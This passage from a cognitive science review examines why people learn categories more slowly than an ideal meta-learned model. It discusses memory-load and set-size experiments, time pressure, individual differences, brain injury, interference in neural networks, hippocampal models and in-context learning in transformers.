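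The one-feature model gives each feature a score of (1 + correct answers) / (2 + trials), counting only the trials on which it looked at that feature. It stays with a feature until it makes an error, then picks a feature with probability proportional to the scores. Suppose it has answered correctly nine times in a row using the best feature and has not tried the others, which still have scores of 0.5. Even the best feature gives a wrong answer one time in ten, and when that happens its score drops from 0.91 to 0.83. The model then has a 36 per cent chance of picking the best feature again if there are four features, and a 10 per cent chance if there are sixteen.

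If every feature is equally good, extra features do no harm, because it doesn't matter which one the model attends to next. They don't help either, because the model never combines them.

This lack of benefit could have meant only that the task was too easy, so Vong and colleagues ran a second experiment with 888 people, in which all the features were equally predictive, at 70, 80 or 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, someone who knew what every feature meant and used them all would be right 78 per cent of the time with four features and 95 per cent with sixteen. People were right 63 per cent of the time in the last block, and the number of features made no difference.

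Vong and colleagues concluded that a learner of limited capacity fits best in almost all conditions. It fits the average results better than the ideal model does, but the one-rule model fits them almost as well. They acknowledge this and rely on fits to individuals, most of whom came closest to the one-feature statistical model. In the hardest conditions, many people came closest to random guessing.

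These individual fits compare each person's accuracy in five blocks of 20 trials with the average curve of each model. Chance moves a person's score in one block by about 10 points, several times the typical difference between the two limited models. Since each model has only one curve per condition, the method mostly sorts people by how accurate they were and gives little information about how they learned.

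Vong and colleagues also say it isn't clear why people use so little of the information. Limited memory may be the reason. Or people may expect most features to be irrelevant or redundant, as they often are outside the laboratory, in which case looking at only a few would be a sensible habit even for someone with plenty of capacity.

### What a good fit can show

Sanborn and colleagues say their simulations barely constrain the number of particles. If its draws favour probable groupings a little more strongly, a learner with 100 particles shows about the same order effect as a learner with one. For a 1978 experiment by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, the best correlations with people's ratings were 0.95 for Anderson's shortcut, 0.90 for one particle and 0.93 for 100.

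Researchers can also limit the learner's record of each item. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* (2024) describes a small network that compresses the three features of one of Shepard's figures into two numbers. It then rebuilds the figure from those numbers twice, once as a member of each category, and picks the category that gives the closer copy. A penalty on precision pulls its record of each figure towards what is typical. BMI applies its penalty to the precision of connections instead of records.

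The researchers simulated 100 learners on Shepard's six problems at each of 50 levels of cost. They used human data from the 120 people in the 1994 replication and 113 people from a 2011 data set. They report that the network still accounts for people's performance when the cost is included, but this does not show that people face such a cost. The researchers also fixed the network's learning rate, which sets how much its connections change after each trial, so how fast it learns depends partly on a number they chose in advance.

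Testing models on a case where their predictions differ can tell us more than comparing how well they fit old data. Bonawitz and colleagues shortened their model learner's memory so that it used only the last one, two or three results when it drew a new hypothesis. These versions fitted the original experiments about as well as the full-memory version. The researchers then showed 20 adults a block that set off the machine eight times in a row, failed twice and then worked twice more. A learner that remembers only the last two results and draws again after the second failure would choose red about 2 per cent of the time, but more than 90 per cent of the adults still said red. The correlation with the group's answers was 0.91 for the full-memory model and 0.05 for the two-result version.

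The experiment rules out that short memory, but the full-memory model has a problem too. Given the group's starting guesses and the blocks' success rates, the Bayesian probability of red is 93 per cent after the eight successes and 60 per cent after the two failures. If people chose colours at random according to those probabilities, about four in ten should have said green after the failures. People who remembered everything and chose the most likely colour would all have said red, but so would people who had settled on red early and stopped paying attention.

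## Tests on people: memory load, time pressure, memory capacity, age and brain injury

Researchers often can't tell from people's answers alone how much of the evidence they remembered. They can learn more by changing how much memory or time people have available and measuring how fast they learn. If the experimenter decides who gets the heavier memory load and when, the load is the likely cause of any difference that follows. Other researchers have compared people who already differ in memory capacity, age or health. These people also differ in many other ways, so the comparisons show only correlations.

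### Learning more pairs at once

The clearest experiments on load ask people to learn arbitrary pairs instead of categories. Anne Collins and Michael Frank published the first of them in 2012. Their 79 participants saw pictures one at a time, pressed one of three keys for each, and were told whether it was right. The right key for a picture stayed the same throughout a block. The number of pictures to learn, called the set size, varied between blocks from two to six. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed these data with six other data sets, for a total of 594 people.

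An ideal learner would master each picture equally fast at every set size, if the key for one picture gives no clue about the key for another. The first press is a guess, which is right a third of the time. A wrong guess leaves two possible keys, so the learner is right two-thirds of the time on the second showing and always from the third showing on. The learner therefore makes one error per picture on average, whether there are two pictures or six.

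People learned almost as fast as an optimal model when they had a few pictures to learn. With more pictures, their accuracy on each one rose more slowly. This held for children, young adults and people with schizophrenia. Every participant worked with several set sizes, so differences between people can't explain the effect of set size.

Other groups have found the same thing. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, accuracy rose with each repetition of a picture, but by less when the set was larger. *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory* reports that accuracy and response speed improved faster in small sets.

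A larger set also means a longer wait before a picture returns. Experimenters usually schedule each picture to return within 2n − 1 trials, where n is the set size, so the wait is at most three trials with two pictures and eleven with six. Collins (2018), in *The Tortoise and the Hare*, estimated the effects of set size and delay separately in 85 people who learned three or six pictures at a time. People made more errors when the set was larger and when more trials had passed since they last got the picture right. So people's memory seems to be limited in both how much it holds and for how long.

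The model that Collins and Frank used combines two processes. One is working memory, the small store in which people keep information active for a short time. In the model, it records each result immediately and perfectly, then gradually loses it. Suppose it loses a fifth of what it holds on every trial. A key just learned has a strength of 1, and a strength of 0.33 means no memory. The strength falls to 0.67 if the picture returns after three trials and to 0.39 after eleven.

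The other process is slow but has no capacity limit. After each key press, it moves its estimate for that key slightly towards the result. If it closes a tenth of the gap each time, its estimate for the right key rises from 0.33 to 0.40 after one correct press and to 0.77 after ten.

A person's choices are a mixture of working memory and the slow process, and working memory has less influence when the set is large. The mixture reproduces the curves, but the slow process alone doesn't, because it learns each picture separately and so predicts the same curve for every set size.

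The rocket experiment resembles a set-size experiment with nine pictures. Each rocket came back after one to 17 trials. Anyone who tried to memorise the rockets had a bigger set to learn than any Collins used, and two rockets that differ in one porthole are easier to confuse than a cat and an elephant. But there were only two possible answers, and the rockets share features, so one rule can cover several of them. The set-size results make it plausible that overloaded memory slows people's learning of the rockets, but they can't show by how much.

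### What the slow process learns

After practice, Collins's 85 participants did an unrelated task for at least ten minutes, then took a surprise test on 54 of the pictures, without feedback. By the end of practice, 66 of the 85 had been more accurate on pictures in sets of three than on those in sets of six. In the test, however, 58 of the 85 did better on pictures they had learned in sets of six. The advantage for sets of six was larger among pictures that people had got right on all of the last six showings.

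Collins explains this by supposing that working memory interferes with the slow process. The slow process learns from surprise, the difference between the result and what the person expected:

$$\delta = r - \left[\eta W + (1-\eta)\,Q\right]$$

Here r is the result (1 for correct), W is the result predicted by working memory, Q is the result predicted by the slow process, and η is the weight of working memory. If a person presses the right key when W is 1 and Q is 0.33, the surprise is 0.67 with no weight on working memory and 0.13 with a weight of 0.8. The slow process therefore learns a fifth as much with the weight of 0.8. With six pictures, working memory is less informative and has less weight, so the slow process learns more.

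A different model, in which working memory simply lowers the slow process's learning rate, fits the choices equally well. Collins prefers the version with shared expectations because it agrees better with recordings of brain activity.

People who need more practice may remember what they learn for longer, but counting the blocks they take to learn doesn't measure this. ERMI stores every trial, so learning slowly would not give it this benefit. Johansen and Palmeri's transfer blocks came during practice, so they don't measure what people remembered afterward.

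In the 2025 paper Collins changed her view of what the slow process does. Each picture has two wrong keys. Someone who learns from mistakes should avoid a key that has already failed, so their later errors should tend to be on the wrong key they have tried less often. People showed this preference with small sets, but with six pictures it disappeared in four of the five data sets that included sets of six. In two data sets, one of them from people aged 8 to 30, late errors in large sets tended to be on the wrong key that people had already pressed more often. General carelessness can't explain this, because people were much more accurate than they would have been if they were careless enough to produce the pattern.

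Collins tried many versions of a slow process that learns from reward, and none reproduced these errors. The slow process that fitted best, which Collins calls habit-like, instead strengthens whichever key the person pressed, right or wrong. If a key's strength starts at 0.33 and the step size is 0.1, a wrong press would lower it to 0.30 under ordinary reward learning but raise it to 0.40 under this rule. In the fitted model, wrong presses still strengthen the key, but by less than right ones.

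A habit process like this can't learn anything useful by itself, and in Collins's simulations it performed at chance. It needs guidance from working memory. If working memory makes the right press a little more common, the habit process strengthens the right key more often than the wrong ones, which makes the right press more common still. When the two processes shared control equally, the habit process came to choose much like a reward learner. The result held in a version of the task with unreliable feedback and 34 participants. Collins doesn't rule out that reward learning plays some part. A model with all three processes fitted less well than the two-process model but could reproduce the errors.

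This helps explain why learning under load is slow. A learner who remembers successes but learns nothing from failures keeps guessing among all three keys until one works, and so makes two errors per picture on average instead of one. That alone wouldn't make people nearly as slow as they are with six pictures, so they must also forget some of their successes.

In a task with two categories, a learner who is told "wrong" can infer the right answer. A habit process would not use that information and would strengthen the wrong answer instead. Smith and Minda's students behaved somewhat like this when they kept putting the exception words in the wrong category. It's only a guess that the same process was at work, because Collins's participants learned pairs with no overall structure, and because the exceptions look like members of the wrong category, which could also explain the errors.

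### Learning categories while doing something else

Another way to reduce the memory people have available is to give them a second task. An experiment published in 2001 did this with 130 students in Santa Barbara, who sorted figures that varied in background colour, symbol colour, symbol shape and number of symbols. In the simple problems, one feature determined the category. In the complex problems, each of three features counted toward one category or the other, and the majority determined the answer, as in Shepard's Type 4 but with an added irrelevant feature. None of the students could state the complex rule, even after they had learned to sort the figures.

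A week after a practice session, the experimenters randomly assigned the students to learn new problems with or without a second task. In the second task, two digits flashed beside each figure for a fifth of a second. The students had to remember which digit was larger in value and which was larger in size until they had sorted the figure and heard whether they were right. Then a word on the screen indicated which of the two digits to report.

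Students given the digits needed more trials to learn. Because the load was assigned at random, this is direct evidence that it slows category learning. Surprisingly, the digits interfered more with the simple problems than with the complex ones. The experimenters concluded that people have two learning systems, one that tests rules in working memory and another that gradually links figures to responses without needing working memory.

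This conclusion depends heavily on how the experimenters measured learning. Students passed a problem once they had sorted eight figures in a row correctly. Someone who used just one of the three voting features would be right 75 per cent of the time and would get eight in a row after about 36 trials on average, without having learned the complex rule. The experimenters also left out every problem that students hadn't passed within 200 trials, which removed the slowest learning. On each student's second pair of problems, the digits no longer interfered more with the simple problem than with the complex one.

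Dagmar Zeithamova and Todd Maddox ran a similar experiment in 2006, also with digits, and reported the same kind of difference. Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2010), in *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning*, tested this difference with state-trace analysis, which plots people's performance on one kind of problem against their performance on the other. If both depend on a single resource, every condition should fall on one rising curve, because anything that reduces the resource lowers both scores. Zeithamova and Maddox's data seemed not to fit on one curve, but the results of three modified replications by Newell and colleagues were consistent with a single curve.

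*Working Memory Does Not Dissociate Between Different Perceptual Categorization Tasks* (Lewandowsky, Yang and colleagues, 2012) attributes the discrepancy to people who were answering at random. Without them, the load affected both kinds of problem alike. Lewandowsky and colleagues think it is right to exclude such people when studying how a task is learned. I would be more careful about excluding them when measuring how much a load slows people down, since the load may have made some of them give up.

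Giving people a second task has other drawbacks. People can put more effort into one task at the expense of the other, and Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that researchers find this difficult to control. In the 2001 experiment, the question about the digits came straight after the feedback, so students had less time to think about why they had been right or wrong. The digits may have slowed their learning by taking away that time rather than by filling up their memory.

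### Less time and more pay

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people puzzles with a time limit. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles. Participants had to colour three central circles so that every patch matched the centre in at least one position. There are eight ways to colour three circles, and only one solved each puzzle. Participants practised four puzzles for 90 trials of ten seconds. They then did 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing the length of each trial beforehand.

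The researchers modelled the probability of choosing colouring y for puzzle x as

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y)\,e^{\beta U_x(y)}}{Z}$$

P(y) is how often the person picks colouring y out of habit, U measures how good it seems for this puzzle, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how much thinking the person has been able to do, so at β = 0 the person chooses by habit alone.

Someone might pick a favourite colouring 40 per cent of the time out of habit, and the right one for the current puzzle 10 per cent of the time. If the right colouring has a U of 1 and all the others have 0, then with β = 1 the person still picks the favourite 34 per cent of the time and the right one only 23 per cent. With β = 3 they pick the right one 69 per cent of the time and the favourite 14 per cent.

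The fitted β rose by about the same amount each time the available time doubled. With less time, people relied more on the colourings they were used to choosing. A version of the model without habits fitted worse, with an average error of 0.050 bits compared with 0.035 for the model with habits.

Time pressure therefore produces systematic errors that the usual decision noise would not capture. But Ortega and Stocker tested choices after training and assumed that people had stopped learning by then, so their experiment did not test whether time pressure slows learning. The rocket experiment had no time limit, so if hurrying explains any of the slow learning there, people must have chosen to hurry.

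Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman combined time pressure and memory load in 2017. They proposed that people estimate probabilities by thinking of a few possibilities, and should think of fewer when rushed or distracted. The results only partly confirmed their model's predictions. Participants judged things they already knew about, so this too is evidence about how people use knowledge, not how they acquire it.

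All these experiments take resources away. A harder test of the explanation is whether people learn faster when they get more resources. Collins's smallest sets come closest to this test, because people learn them almost as fast as an ideal learner would. The same people also did the blocks with larger sets, so it is unlikely that they were simply bored or unwilling. None of these experiments varied the pay. Ortega and Stocker paid everyone ten dollars, and Collins's participants received cash or course credits.

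### Memory capacity and learning speed

People differ in how much they can hold in working memory, and psychologists measure this with tests such as remembering a list while doing something else. In 2011 Stephan Lewandowsky gave people four working memory tests, some verbal and some spatial, and had them learn all six of Shepard's problems. People with more capacity made fewer errors on every problem.

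Lewandowsky analysed the scores with structural equation modelling, which estimates an underlying quantity from what several tests have in common, so the quirks of any one test matter less. A single quantity was enough to describe each person's ability on all six problems, and it was strongly related to memory capacity.

*Why Does Higher Working Memory Capacity Help You Learn?* (Lloyd, Sanborn and colleagues, 2017) proposes an explanation based on a particle filter. Each particle is a small decision tree, a sequence of splits such as "if black, then A; if white, look at the shape". After every trial, the learner tries a random change to each tree. Capacity is the number of trees the learner can keep, and a learner with more trees is less likely to get stuck on a bad one.

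The simulated learners learned slightly faster with more trees. As the number of trees went from one to 100, the average learning rate stayed between about 0.34 and 0.42, a gain of less than 25%, most of which came from the first 20 trees. On the same problems, the learning rates that Jagadish and colleagues fitted to ERMI and to people differ by a factor of nearly three. If capacity works as Lloyd and colleagues suppose, it can explain differences between people but only a small part of the difference between people and ERMI.

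Memory capacity also seems to affect how well people change their approach. In a 2012 experiment by David Sewell and Lewandowsky, people sorted rectangles that had a bar somewhere along the base. The experimenters steered them towards one of two equally effective strategies, then told them to switch. People with more capacity switched more completely when sorting new rectangles. Lloyd and colleagues' model reproduced this too, since a learner with more trees is more likely to have one that suits the new strategy. This may be relevant to the rocket task, where people moved from single features to several without being told to.

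DeCaro, Carlson and colleagues (2009) describe an earlier experiment in which people with less working memory were faster to learn the complex kind of problem from the 2001 study. They had suggested that people who can't keep several rules in mind give up on rules sooner and rely on slow association instead. Ian Tharp and Alan Pickering objected that the test for having learned was too easy to pass. When DeCaro and colleagues used a stricter test, people with more working memory did better on both kinds of problem.

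Lewandowsky and colleagues then ran two larger tests with striped patches that are hard to memorise or describe in words. Memory capacity was strongly related to learning, whether or not the task required people to combine information from two dimensions. People with more capacity were also better at settling on the strategy that suited the task. Another study tested 173 people on a task that could be solved with several strategies. Capacity predicted how fast they learned but not which strategy they chose.

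These results are all correlational. Memory capacity is correlated with general ability, and people who concentrate on a memory test will probably concentrate on a sorting task too. The Type 1 results are a reason to take these other explanations seriously. Even a learner that remembers one rule at a time solves Type 1 faster than people do, so it's odd that people with more memory capacity do better on it. Either they use the extra capacity to consider several rules at once, as Lloyd and colleagues suggest, or the memory tests measure something broader than capacity, such as the ability to stay focused on a task.

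### Older learners and people with schizophrenia

Working memory declines with age, so if it limits how fast people learn categories, older people should learn them more slowly. Simon Badham and colleagues gave participants four of Shepard's problems and found that older people learned less well than younger people, but the gap was larger for the less complex categories. If older people learned less well because they could hold fewer rules or figures in memory, the gap should have been largest on the problems that require the most memory.

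Badham and colleagues' models suggested another explanation, that older people sort the figures into fewer clusters and so group together figures they need to keep apart. This is also a limit, but it affects how finely people represent the figures, not how many trials they remember.

Set-size experiments can show whether a group that learns slowly has a weak memory or a weak slow process. People rely almost entirely on working memory with two pictures and much more on the slow process with six, so the two weaknesses produce different curves. *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay* attributes older people's apparent learning deficit to working memory that fades faster. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age* describes a similar finding in schizophrenia, where working memory accounted for all of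 an apparent learning deficit. Collins's schizophrenia data come from 49 patients and 36 healthy people.

These comparisons support the idea that weak memory can look like slow learning. But they depend on a model whose parts may be revised, as Collins's view of the slow process was. Older and younger people also differ in eyesight, speed, schooling and familiarity with computers, and patients often take medication.

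### Brain injury and adolescence in a bounded model

Binz and Schulz trained a network, RR-RL², to earn as much as possible within a cap on its description length. Their model makes a prediction about people whose resources have changed. Researchers cannot ask a participant to use a shorter algorithm, so Binz and Schulz looked at the effects of brain injury and growing up.

In 1994 Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain. The patients did the Iowa Gambling Task, which consists of a hundred choices among four options.

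| Options | Reward every time | Average penalty | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky ones | 100 | 125 | −25 |
| Two safe ones | 50 | 25 | +25 |

Healthy people try all the options and after a while move to the safe ones. The patients kept choosing the risky ones and did worse than chance no matter how long they played.

Binz and Schulz trained networks on many invented problems of this general kind, with different rewards and penalties, and then gave them the Iowa task. Networks with a long description length mostly chose the safe options, but those with a short enough one mostly chose the risky options. Each option's reward is the same every time and easy to learn, whereas its penalty comes irregularly and varies in size. A network that can track only one of them tracks the reward, which is twice as large for the risky options.

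This is a neat explanation of why limited learners can do worse than someone who guesses. Here the limit leads the network to settle on the wrong answer rather than slowing its learning, and more practice doesn't help, while people on Shepard's problems kept improving to the end. The comparison with patients is also loose, because Binz and Schulz didn't fit description lengths to the patients' choices, and the theory doesn't explain why damage to this region in particular should act like a shortage of bits.

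For adolescence, they used data from Leah Somerville and colleagues, who tested 147 people aged 12 to 28 on 160 problems each. Each problem had two slot machines. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, and then the participant had either one free choice or six. Exploring is worth more with six choices left, because participants have time to use what they learn.

The researchers looked at the first free choice. If a person had seen one machine once and the other three times, picking the less familiar one counted as directed exploration. If they had seen each machine twice, picking the one that looked worse counted as random exploration. People of all ages did more random exploration when they had six choices left. Only directed exploration became more sensitive to the number of choices left as people got older.

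As with age, the number of choices left affected directed exploration more in networks with longer description lengths, but its effect on random exploration didn't depend on description length. Description length was only about half as strongly linked to directed exploration as age was. Binz and Schulz suspected that people expect noisier rewards than the experiment gave them. When they retrained the networks with 50 per cent more noise, the difference shrank but remained.

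The split is a better match than a single trend would be, because a model in which everything improves with capacity would have predicted random exploration incorrectly. But age is a proxy for capacity here, and a 12-year-old and a 28-year-old differ in many other ways. The first free choice also doesn't measure how fast anyone learns.

### The sixteen-block result

None of these experiments tested the finding that people need sixteen or more blocks to generalise as ERMI does after two. Collins's participants had no new pictures to sort. The experiments that gave people a second task counted the trials they needed to reach a standard, and Lewandowsky's work on Shepard's problems counted errors on figures that people saw repeatedly. Sewell and Lewandowsky did test new items, but their participants were told which strategy to use.

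A direct test could use Johansen and Palmeri's nine rockets and assign people at random to three groups. One group would practise as usual, one would remember digits on every trial, and one would have all the earlier rockets and their labels on display, as ERMI in effect does. Everyone would sort the seven new rockets after every block, which would also fill the gap in the data between blocks 8 and 16. If memory for earlier rockets limits how fast people learn, the group with the display should reach the later pattern of generalisation within a few blocks, and the group remembering digits should take longer than usual. If people with the display still need sixteen blocks, something else is slowing them down, perhaps the time they take to notice which features matter or their expectations about the categories.

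## Slow learning as a result of how brains are built

A person with spare capacity could still learn slowly because of how the brain stores what it learns. If new lessons change the same connections that hold old ones, fast learning damages the old ones. This explanation concerns architecture, meaning how a learner's parts store information and pass it on. Jagadish and colleagues listed it separately from limited resources among their possible reasons why people learn more slowly than ERMI.

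### How new learning overwrites old

A very small network can show the damage. It has four weights, one for each feature of a rocket, and codes each feature as −1 or +1. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. An output of +1 means category A, and −1 means category B. After each rocket, the network receives the right answer and adjusts its weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w\cdot x)\,x$$

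Here x is the rocket's features, y is the right answer, w·x is the network's output and η is the step size. One adjustment corrects the output completely when η = 0.25 and closes a tenth of the gap when η = 0.025.

Suppose the weights start at zero and the network practises one rocket until it is perfect, then moves on to the next.

| Practised so far | Output for 0001 (A) | Output for 0011 (B) | Output for 1001 (B) |
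|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| then 0011 | +0.25 | −1 | +0.5 |
| then 1001 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

The network ends up classifying rocket 0001 as B, although it once classified it correctly and all the feedback it received was correct. The other two rockets each differ from 0001 in a single feature, so learning them changes how the network classifies 0001.

Smaller steps help only if the network also sees the rockets in mixed order. If it learns each rocket perfectly before moving on to the next, it ends with the same weights whatever the step size. Some sets of weights, such as −3, −1, −3 and −2, sort all nine practice rockets correctly, and the network will approach such a set if it takes small steps and sees the nine in random order.

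McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe interleaved learning, in which small steps let changes shared by many examples build up, while changes specific to one example tend to cancel out. They point out that much of what people know about robins probably comes from experience with other birds.

Smaller adjustments make a learner's estimates steadier but slow its learning. Suppose a feature goes with category A 75 per cent of the time, and a learner adjusts its estimate of that figure after each example. If it closes half the gap between its estimate and the latest outcome (100 per cent for category A, 0 otherwise), it gets halfway to 75 per cent in one trial on average, but its estimate then typically swings 25 points either way. If it closes a twentieth of the gap, the swings shrink to 7 points,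 but getting halfway takes 14 trials.

The labels in the rocket experiment were always right, so people had no such swings to smooth out. But their brains might still have used a step size suited to everyday life.

### A fast store beside the slow one

An animal that could learn only in small steps would need many visits to remember one dangerous place. McClelland and colleagues propose that mammals avoid this problem with a second learning system in and around the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. This system stores an event after one experience and later reactivates the memory, and each reactivation slightly changes the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Only a small share of hippocampal neurons respond to any one event, so similar events activate mostly different neurons, which keeps new memories from overwriting old ones. In the toy network, this would be like giving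 each rocket its own weights.

The main evidence comes from amnesia. A patient known as HM, who had large parts of the hippocampal system removed on both sides, could barely form new memories of events but kept his general intelligence and his memories of the distant past. In some severe cases, memory loss reaches back 15 years or more. Monkeys with similar damage poorly remembered what they had learned two or four weeks before surgery, but their older memories were unaffected. Recordings from rats also show that hippocampal cells that fired together while the animals explored tend to fire together again during sleep.

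The theory explains why the neocortex takes weeks or years to absorb knowledge, but it doesn't obviously explain why people need 144 trials or more to learn about rockets. A healthy hippocampus is well suited to memorising nine rockets and their labels, and people could in principle sort new rockets by comparing them with those memories.

The theory could still explain the delay if people sort new items mostly with the slow system, and some evidence suggests they can. McClelland and colleagues cite studies in which amnesic patients were as good as healthy people at judging whether new items came from the same prototype as items they had studied, though their kind of brain damage severely impairs learning arbitrary pairs of words. Across category-learning studies, patients with hippocampal damage tend to have partial deficits, so the hippocampus contributes but isn't the only region involved.

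### A model hippocampus that learns categories

Sučević and Schapiro (2023), in *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning*, built a network that follows the anatomy of the hippocampus and has two pathways. One learns fast and gives similar items separate patterns of activity, while the other takes learning steps a tenth as large and lets the patterns overlap. They suggest that the slower pathway picks up regularities within minutes or hours, whereas the neocortex takes days to years. The slower pathway would therefore learn on about the timescale of a laboratory experiment.

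In their first simulation, the network learned 15 drawings of satellites in three categories over 140 training trials, compared with an average of about 122 for people in the original experiment. The researchers then tested the network on new satellites and measured the share of its output that went to the right category. Guessing would score 0.33. The whole network scored 0.94, and the fast pathway alone scored 0.53. The slow pathway alone reached a perfect score relatively early in training.

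So small steps didn't hold this network back on new items. The fast pathway did, because it kept bringing in details of particular satellites.

The simulation doesn't show that a brain-like design makes people slow. It included no ideal learner for comparison, and people sorted the satellites well very early on, when the network could not. The step sizes mostly came from earlier models. In another simulation, the researchers had to make the slow pathway's steps even smaller because the items overlapped so much that larger steps could disrupt learning. The toy network had the same problem, and rockets that differ only in a porthole also overlap a great deal.

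### Learning without changing any connections

ERMI can't overwrite anything during an experiment, because its connection weights stay fixed and it keeps a record of every trial. Computer scientists call this in-context learning, in which new examples change the network's activity but not its weights. In ordinary, in-weight learning, errors change the weights.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, compare the two with how people learn from different practice orders. When a simple rule separates two categories, such as "short lines are A, long lines are B", people learn better if they practice one category at a time (a blocking advantage). When the answer depends on length and angle together, they learn better if the examples are mixed (an interleaving advantage). In the human study behind these claims, the advantages were modest,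 at 0.47 and 0.33 standard deviations, and the evidence that they depend on the type of category was fairly weak (p = 0.04).

Russin and colleagues built transformers much like ERMI and gave them 32 labelled items from a set of 64. For both kinds of category, a network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with mixed practice than with grouped practice. With grouped practice, its accuracy on category A fell sharply while it trained on category B, as happened with rocket 0001.

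They then trained networks on 12,000 simple-rule tasks until the networks could learn new ones in context. With their weights frozen, the networks did well on new rule tasks, especially with grouped practice, but struggled when both features mattered. When the researchers let the weights change, the networks showed both human effects. If a rule worked, the networks made few errors, so their weights hardly changed. Otherwise, the errors changed the weights, and mixed practice worked better.

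The grouping advantage came from training, because all 12,000 tasks presented their examples in groups. Russin and colleagues checked this and say their work does not settle whether the human advantage comes from the brain's architecture or from experience. Two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, had a similar advantage on a related task without special training.

If people learn partly by changing connections in small steps, they would lag behind ERMI even with perfect memory of past trials. They should lag most when they can't find a short rule, because they would then depend on this slow learning. On Shepard's problems, people beat ERMI only on Types 1 and 2, which fits this prediction but fits a poor memory for individual figures equally well.

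In another experiment, Russin and colleagues imitated a heavier load on working memory by making the networks ignore each earlier example with some probability. The more examples a network ignored, the worse it generalised from a few examples and the longer its weights took to learn the task. It also made more errors while learning, and those errors changed its weights more, so it remembered more when later tested without access to the examples. People who learn under a heavy memory load also learn more slowly but retain more.

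So the two explanations can work together. A limit on memory makes learning depend more on changes to connections, which happen slowly. The size of the networks' delay can't be compared directly with people's, because the researchers chose the step size and, in the category task, each change to the weights drew on a batch of 32 examples. Training steps therefore can't be converted into human trials.

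### Wiring costs

The architectural work that Jagadish and colleagues cite, *Building artificial neural circuits for domain-general cognition* (Achterberg, Assem and colleagues, 2023), reviews how the brain's layout might help engineers build more flexible AI. It contains no experiment on category learning or learning speed.

Growing and maintaining brain connections takes energy, and so does sending signals along them, especially over long distances. Brains therefore have many short connections within regions and a few well-connected hubs between them. Achterberg and colleagues think three features of this layout support flexible thinking: signals travel around long loops, some pairs of regions communicate much better than others, and connections can change temporarily while a person works on a problem.

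The loops point to a difference between people and ERMI. As the review explains, a transformer takes in a whole sequence at once, so it never has to hold the past in memory. A brain gets one rocket at a time and has to keep whatever it will need later circulating or stored. This could well make people learn more slowly, although the review doesn't say so. According to the review, temporary changes in connections should allow rapid learning.

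Other researchers have built networks with limits on their wiring. *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* describes networks that must learn a simple inference task with sparse connections and whose units have positions in three-dimensional space. Such training typically adds a penalty for each connection that grows with its strength and length. The aim was to see whether such limits produce brain-like networks. This line of work has not shown that these limits make networks learn categories more slowly.

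However, *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, a later paper, reports that networks with units arranged according to the brain's geometry had a learning advantage over networks that only had task inputs and outputs confined to particular brain systems. Both kinds of network were constrained, so this doesn't show that constrained networks learn faster than unconstrained ones. The networks with brain-like geometry acquired it early and partly lost it as they learned the task, which might slow learning. Testing this would require training them on categories with and without the wiring penalty.

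### Prototypes and exemplars in brain scans

Brain architecture could also affect the order in which people learn. If the hippocampus stores single events immediately and the neocortex extracts general patterns later, people should rely on remembered exemplars first and prototypes later. But the students Smith and Minda tested seemed to start with prototypes and move to exemplars.

In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) looked for both kinds of memory while people learned. They scanned participants' brains throughout, as they studied cartoon animals of two species, with eight features each, and took four short tests along the way and a longer one at the end.

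For each test animal, they calculated its similarity to the two species' prototypes and its similarity to the animals the person had studied. They looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with one of those numbers. During learning, activity in the front part of the hippocampus and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed similarity to the prototypes. Regions at the side of the frontal and parietal lobes followed similarity to the studied animals.

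Both kinds of signal tended to grow during learning, and neither replaced the other. The exemplar signals were detectable only in the second half. In the final test only the prototype signals remained, which the researchers had not expected.

If both kinds of memory form in parallel, a person's late switch to exemplar-like answers may reflect a change in which memory guides them. But the analysis covered 29 people, so it could easily have missed a shift, and several of the signals only just reached statistical significance. The participants also learned by looking at labelled animals rather than by guessing and getting feedback, and the researchers designed the task to encourage both kinds of memory.

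Of two earlier studies, one from 2013 found only exemplar signals and one from 2018 found only prototype signals. The studies used different categories, pictures and analyses, so the kind of category may determine which memories people form.

Learning exceptions to a rule may depend on different brain connections than learning items that follow it. *Complementary white matter networks support flexible concept learning* used scans of the brain's long-distance wiring and found that how well people learned rule-following items was related to tracts linking distant parts of the cortex, while how well they learned exceptions was related to deeper connections. This might help explain why Smith and Minda's students took so long to learn the exception words, but the finding is a correlation between people and doesn't show that one network learns more slowly than the other.

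### The shape of the delay

The toy network would be slow in the way people are only if it relied on single features at first. Suppose it starts from zero, sees the nine practice rockets in random order in every block, and closes a tenth of the gap each time. The table compares its average output for the seven new rockets with the answers of a person who looks only at the first feature, and with the category most people chose at the end of the experiment.

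| New rocket | First feature only | Network after 1 block | Network in the long run | People after 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | A | +0.3 | +1.6 | A |
| 0110 | A | +0.05 | +0.4 | A |
| 1100 | B | +0.05 | +0.4 | A |
| 0111 | A | −0.1 | −0.5 | B |
| 1101 | B | −0.1 | −0.5 | B |
| 1010 | B | −0.15 | −0.6 | B |
| 1011 | B | −0.3 | −1.5 | B |

The network agrees with people on all seven, including 1010, on which ERMI was undecided. But it already leans the right way after one block, and further practice mainly makes its answers stronger. They reach half their final strength after three to five blocks, or 30 to 50 with steps ten times smaller. A researcher could therefore match the sixteen blocks just by choosing a step size, but the network would still never go through a stage of relying on one feature.

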